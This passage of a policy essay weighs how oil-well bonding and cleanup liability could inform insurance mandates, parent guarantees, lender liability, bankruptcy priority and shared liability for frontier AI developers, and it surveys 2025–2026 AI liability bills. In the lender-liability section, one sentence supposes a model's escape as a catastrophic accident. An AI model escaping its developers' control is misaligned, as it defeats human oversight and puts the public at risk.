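Texas now has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, according to Inside Climate News' *Low-Producing Oil Wells in Texas Cause Headaches for Landowners*. Texas Public Radio's *New Railroad Commissioner Jon Rosenthal hopes to double budget for agency* (2026) reports that the state plugged more than 2,000 orphan wells in its last fiscal year, a record, but had more at the end of the year than at the start.

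This doesn't contradict Boomhower's findings, because there might have been even more orphaned wells without the law. But the bonds are far too small to cover cleanup. The news outlets ProPublica and Capital & Main found that Texas held $565 million in bonds against an estimated cleanup cost of $37.9 billion. Across the 15 states that produce nearly all American oil and gas, bonds covered less than 2% of the cost.

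CORE Petro, a family company that runs old wells in West Texas, has posted a $50,000 bond. One of its owners told Inside Climate News that the company couldn't afford to plug all its wells even if it wanted to. A company like this loses $50,000 if it abandons its wells and much more if it cleans them up, so the bond gives it little reason to clean up. The Texas rule may have worked in 2002 largely because somebody had to vouch for each driller, which would explain why it did more to remove the weakest companies than to pay for cleanup decades later.

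Companies can also delay paying to plug a well by keeping it producing a little oil. Texas counts an oil well as active if it produces one barrel a month for a year. A 2025 law requires companies to plug some wells that have been inactive for at least 15 years, but a well that produces a barrel a month doesn't count as inactive.

Other owners sell their wells. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarizes a study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, who followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states between 1992 and 2023. Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar wells that hadn't been sold, and the gap was widest when the buyer was small. The gap may be partly because owners chose their worst wells to sell. In Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells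 Become Orphans?*, Armitage recommends requiring adequate bonds from the start of a well's life. The well is about to make money then, and the company that earns it has often gone by the end of the well's life.

Politicians find it hard to raise bond amounts. In 2024 the federal government increased its minimum bond for all of a company's wells in one state from $25,000 to $500,000. The next administration then gave companies more time to comply while it considers further deregulation, according to BLM's *Oil and Gas Bonding*. New Mexico approved higher bonds in 2026, and a Republican state senator objected that big companies from Texas could afford them while local ones couldn't. Officials replied that companies with few idle wells would get a discount, according to KANW's *New Mexico plugs record number of abandoned oil and gas wells* (2026). The discount is sensible because it ties the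 size of the bond to the chance that the state will need it.

### Companies that regulators are afraid to bankrupt

An oil or gas company with huge unfunded cleanup costs can become hard to punish, because if a regulator forces it to pay and it goes bankrupt, the state becomes responsible for its wells. Macey, Baer and Drall argue in *Too Liable To Regulate* that fear of this outcome already protects some of the worst-placed companies in the fossil fuel industry.

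Macey and colleagues' main example is Diversified Energy, which owned about 68,000 wells, many bought from larger companies such as Chevron and EQT. They estimate that plugging those wells would cost $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion, more than three times the company's 2023 revenue. In 2021 Pennsylvania agreed that Diversified had to plug only 50 abandoned wells a year there. At that rate, plugging the wells it already has in the state would take about 740 years. Macey and colleagues can only infer why Pennsylvania was so lenient, but one possible reason they give is that the state feared the company would go bankrupt.

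Their evidence about an insurer-like company is more direct. Indemnity National guarantees about 70% of the bonds that West Virginia requires coal companies to buy as financial assurance that they will restore their mines. Better-funded sureties had left as coal declined. When a large mining company laid off its workforce in 2020, state officials decided not to collect on its bonds because they concluded that doing so would probably make Indemnity insolvent.

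Colorado has been tougher. It ordered K.P. Kauffman, which owns about 1,200 mostly idle or low-producing wells, to post $133 million. The company says this will put it out of business, and is fighting the state in five court cases. If the company fails, the number of orphan wells in Colorado could roughly double from the current 994, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Colorado losing ground in fight to clean up record number* (2026). Colorado may well be right to insist, but collecting the money would have been much easier years ago.

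### Insurance that developers can't sell to themselves

Macey and colleagues want companies to set aside the full cost of cleanup in advance. This works for oil wells, since every well eventually needs plugging and the cost is fairly predictable. It suits AI badly, because making every developer lock up $100 billion for an accident it may never cause would be extremely wasteful. Insurance needs much less money because it spreads the cost of rare accidents.

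Trout would require a few leading developers to each buy perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance against specific catastrophes, from an insurer other than their own captive. If the law applied to whoever trains or tests a frontier model, a developer couldn't avoid the requirement by moving the work into a subsidiary, because the subsidiary would need a policy too.

However, a $2 billion policy is small compared with the harm. In the running example, a subsidiary with $1 billion in assets and a $2 billion policy would save only $10 million a year in premium and $5 million of its own expected losses by taking the $200 million safety measure. The measure wouldn't pay for itself until the policy reached $39 billion, nearly twice the largest policy Trout thinks a company can buy.

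So a mandate on this scale would work mainly through insurers' ability to refuse coverage. A developer without insurance couldn't legally train frontier models, so developers would have to accept almost any reasonable condition to get a policy. The Texas evidence is encouraging, because sureties seem to have screened out bad drillers even though the bonds were small. But sureties could look up a driller's violations, while an AI insurer would have to rely on tests with no established connection to catastrophes.

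The ban on captives would need careful drafting, because a developer could buy a policy from an outside insurer that then passes nearly all the risk to the developer's captive. The outside insurer would then have little reason to inspect the developer. To prevent this, regulators could require the outside insurer to keep a large share of the risk.

They would also have to make sure the insurer could pay. Trout describes regulating insurers as more or less a solved problem. That seems fair for ordinary insurance, but Indemnity National shows what can happen when the good insurers leave and one weak company takes over most of a market. Trout's preferred insurer, a mutual owned by the developers, could end up in the same position, because it would have only a handful of members to draw on and a catastrophe would probably hurt all of them at once.

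Compulsory insurance also makes it harder to enter the industry. In Texas many tiny drillers left, which was mostly good for the environment, but the cost of arranging cover can also keep out small companies that would have been careful. Trout avoids most of this problem by covering only the leading developers. The law would then need a threshold, and one possible model is the policy framework behind a draft federal bill from Anthropic. It applies only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Companies could split themselves up to stay below the threshold, unless the law counted companies under common control together, as the 2004 law on unemployment insurance records does.

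### Guarantees from parents and former owners

Requiring parent companies to guarantee their AI subsidiaries would be cheaper, since nobody would have to pay a premium. If a parent with $100 billion had to pay for its thinly funded subsidiary's accidents, the group would again have reason to buy the safety measure. Victims wouldn't have to pierce the corporate veil, so they wouldn't have to prove that the parent had an improper purpose.

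A parent company's guarantee adds little, though, if the parent is nearly as poor as the subsidiary, and a rich parent could pay its money out to shareholders before victims win in court. A government could require the parent to keep a minimum amount of assets, or to post a deposit if its assets fall below that minimum.

A parent guarantee also doesn't cover work that a developer sells or licenses to an independent company. Macey and colleagues suggest that former owners of oil wells could remain liable, so that Chevron would gain less by selling old wells to a company that can't plug them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has proposed something similar for AI developers. It published two model bills in July 2026 for state legislators to adapt.

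One proposal, summarized by the Future of Life Institute (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. If several developers had contributed to the model, they would be jointly and severally liable, meaning that a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and they would then divide the cost according to how much of the harm each had caused. A second proposal, the Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat frontier models as products and allow joint and several liability for companies throughout the AI supply chain.

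These rules would make it much less useful to leave a dangerous model with a company that has no money. A developer would have a reason to check its partners' plans and whether they had insurance. It might also refuse to work with startups because it could end up paying for their carelessness, and that would leave the market to a few rich companies.

### Liability for lenders

Banks can check on a company before lending to it, and they could have a stronger reason to do so if they shared its liability. A change in American pollution law provides a test of this. In 1996, Congress reduced the risk that lenders with a claim on polluted property would have to pay for its cleanup.

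Bellon (2026), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, compared companies whose lenders gained more from the change with companies whose lenders gained less. The first group polluted more and cut its investment in pollution control by 14.7%, while production and employment changed only slightly. Bellon (2021), an earlier draft of the same study, also found 17.5% more violations of environmental rules, and larger effects at companies close to bankruptcy. These results fit well with what happened after the *Bestfoods* ruling, two years after the change, when plants with newly protected parent companies did less to prevent pollution.

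Bellon finds that lenders facing more liability charge more for their loans, which gives companies a financial reason to pollute less. They may also lend for shorter periods, so that borrowers have to satisfy them again to get a new loan. A similar rule for AI could give banks a reason to ask about a developer's safeguards before financing its data centers.

But pollution law made lenders liable through polluted property, and a model's escape doesn't contaminate the data center. Congress or the states would therefore have to create a new basis for liability. Banks also know how to test soil, but few could judge a frontier developer's safety tests. A developer could avoid the rule by selling shares to raise money or by renting computing power instead of borrowing to buy it. Anthropic does a great deal of both. The higher interest would most affect developers that need to borrow, and borrowing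 is already expensive for OpenAI.

### Putting victims first in bankruptcy

A developer that borrows against its assets puts its lenders ahead of accident victims. Lawmakers could reverse that order. Texas's claim on an insolvent driller's assets already ranks above secured debt, according to Boomhower's appendix. The energy research group IEEFA says cleanup duties have high priority in American bankruptcies generally.

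In the earlier example, a developer with $10 billion in assets borrowed $8 billion against them for its shareholders, which cut the safety measure's value to shareholders to $10 million a year. If victims had to be paid before the lender, they would get the full $10 billion after an accident and the lender would get nothing. The lender would charge about $80 million a year for that risk, or half as much if the developer adopted the measure. That saving would bring the measure's value to shareholders back to $50 million a year, what it was before the company borrowed.

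That calculation holds only if the lender can see whether the developer has adopted the measure. Putting victims first also changes who gets the company's money without adding any, so $50 million still can't pay for a $200 million precaution. The bankruptcy lawyer Kelli Norfleet described the same limit in the case of a polluting Texas oil company, saying "If the money is gone, the money is gone," in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026).

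### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of it, all the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest. Friedman models this on the associations through which American insurers cover a failed insurer's debts. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

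Suppose the developer with $10 billion has four rivals that would split the unpaid damages equally. After a $100 billion accident, each would owe $22.5 billion. If the annual chance of such an accident is 1%, each rival's expected cost is $225 million a year, and the safety measure would save it $112.5 million of that. No rival would pay $200 million for the measure alone, but together the four would save $450 million, so they could profitably share the cost or press the first developer to adopt the measure.

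Friedman expects developers to respond this way. They might agree on safety standards and outside audits, share tools for controlling models, or set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. They know the technology better than any regulator and can act faster. The proposal also works alongside insurance, which would pay first.

The risky developer itself still saves only $50 million by adopting the measure, so adoption depends on whether its rivals can make it act. Rivals may be slow to do so. Nuclear operators shared one another's liability for four years before they began inspecting one another's plants seriously, and they did so only after an accident. AI developers would also have to reveal secrets that their competitors could use.

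The companies would also need permission to cooperate. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under American antitrust law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. That exemption would be hard to write, because an agreement to delay dangerous models protects the public but also spares the leading companies from competition, and the same companies could set safety standards that a newcomer can't afford to meet. Joining the group would also make a newcomer immediately liable for accidents at much larger companies, which would be a further barrier.

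Careful developers would pay for careless ones. Friedman answers that safer companies would owe less, but computing power and revenue are poor measures of how careful a company is. Colorado has a similar problem with the annual fees that pay for plugging its orphan wells. It charges $285 for a productive well and $155 for a less productive one, although companies are more likely to abandon the less productive wells. The fund is also falling behind, since about 300 wells are orphaned each year and 161 were plugged in the last fiscal year.

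Sharing the bill could also make a developer less careful, because it knows others will pay. Friedman would limit this by making the others pay only once the developer responsible had run out of money, which would leave its incentive to be careful no weaker than it is today. He also considers triggering the shared payments earlier, for example to save a developer that is close to a safety breakthrough. Almost any developer could claim to be in that position, so an early trigger looks like a mistake. Friedman suggests lending the developer the money, which would help if the developer survived long enough to repay the loan.

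Restructuring would remain a problem under shared liability. A subsidiary with $1 billion would run out of money almost immediately and leave its rivals with a $99 billion bill. The rivals would at least have a strong reason to object to such subsidiaries before an accident, which future victims can't do. But a rival could also put its own AI business in a subsidiary with few assets and avoid paying its share too. Shared liability would therefore work much better if parent companies had to guarantee their subsidiaries' liabilities. Even then, the whole group couldn't pay for a $10 trillion disaster, and the value of its members would collapse just when they had to pay.

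### What lawmakers have done

None of the main AI safety laws that American states passed in 2025 and 2026 appears to require developers to carry insurance. They rely on disclosure and, increasingly, on audits. Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, requires outside audits from 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compared bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while modest bills that matched what companies already did became law. An insurance mandate of the kind Trout wants would be among the demanding proposals.

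Some members of Congress want to make AI developers easier to sue. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill that would let people sue developers for negligence or under strict liability. It would also stop companies from using contracts to waive or unreasonably limit their liability (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). A House Democrat floated another draft in October to help people harmed by AI sue its developers (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026).

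Other proposals would override state laws. A draft released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would block, for three years, state rules on how companies build AI models, but leave general consumer protection laws in place. Courts might have to decide whether a state law imposing strict liability only on frontier developers counts as such a rule. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a floor vote on a combined bill in December.

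In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a bill to shield AI developers from lawsuits if they disclose how their systems work. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use AI would remain responsible for their own mistakes. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness or self-driving cars, according to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*.

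An Illinois bill, SB 3444, went further on catastrophes, and OpenAI supported it. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2026, and it was still in committee in April, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) doesn't list it among the laws enacted by August 3.

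The bill would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" if it hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. These harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore owe $900 million after a $900 million accident, but nothing after a $100 billion one. In the running example, the safety measure would save such a developer nothing, however much money it had, and no insurer would need to charge it for the risk.
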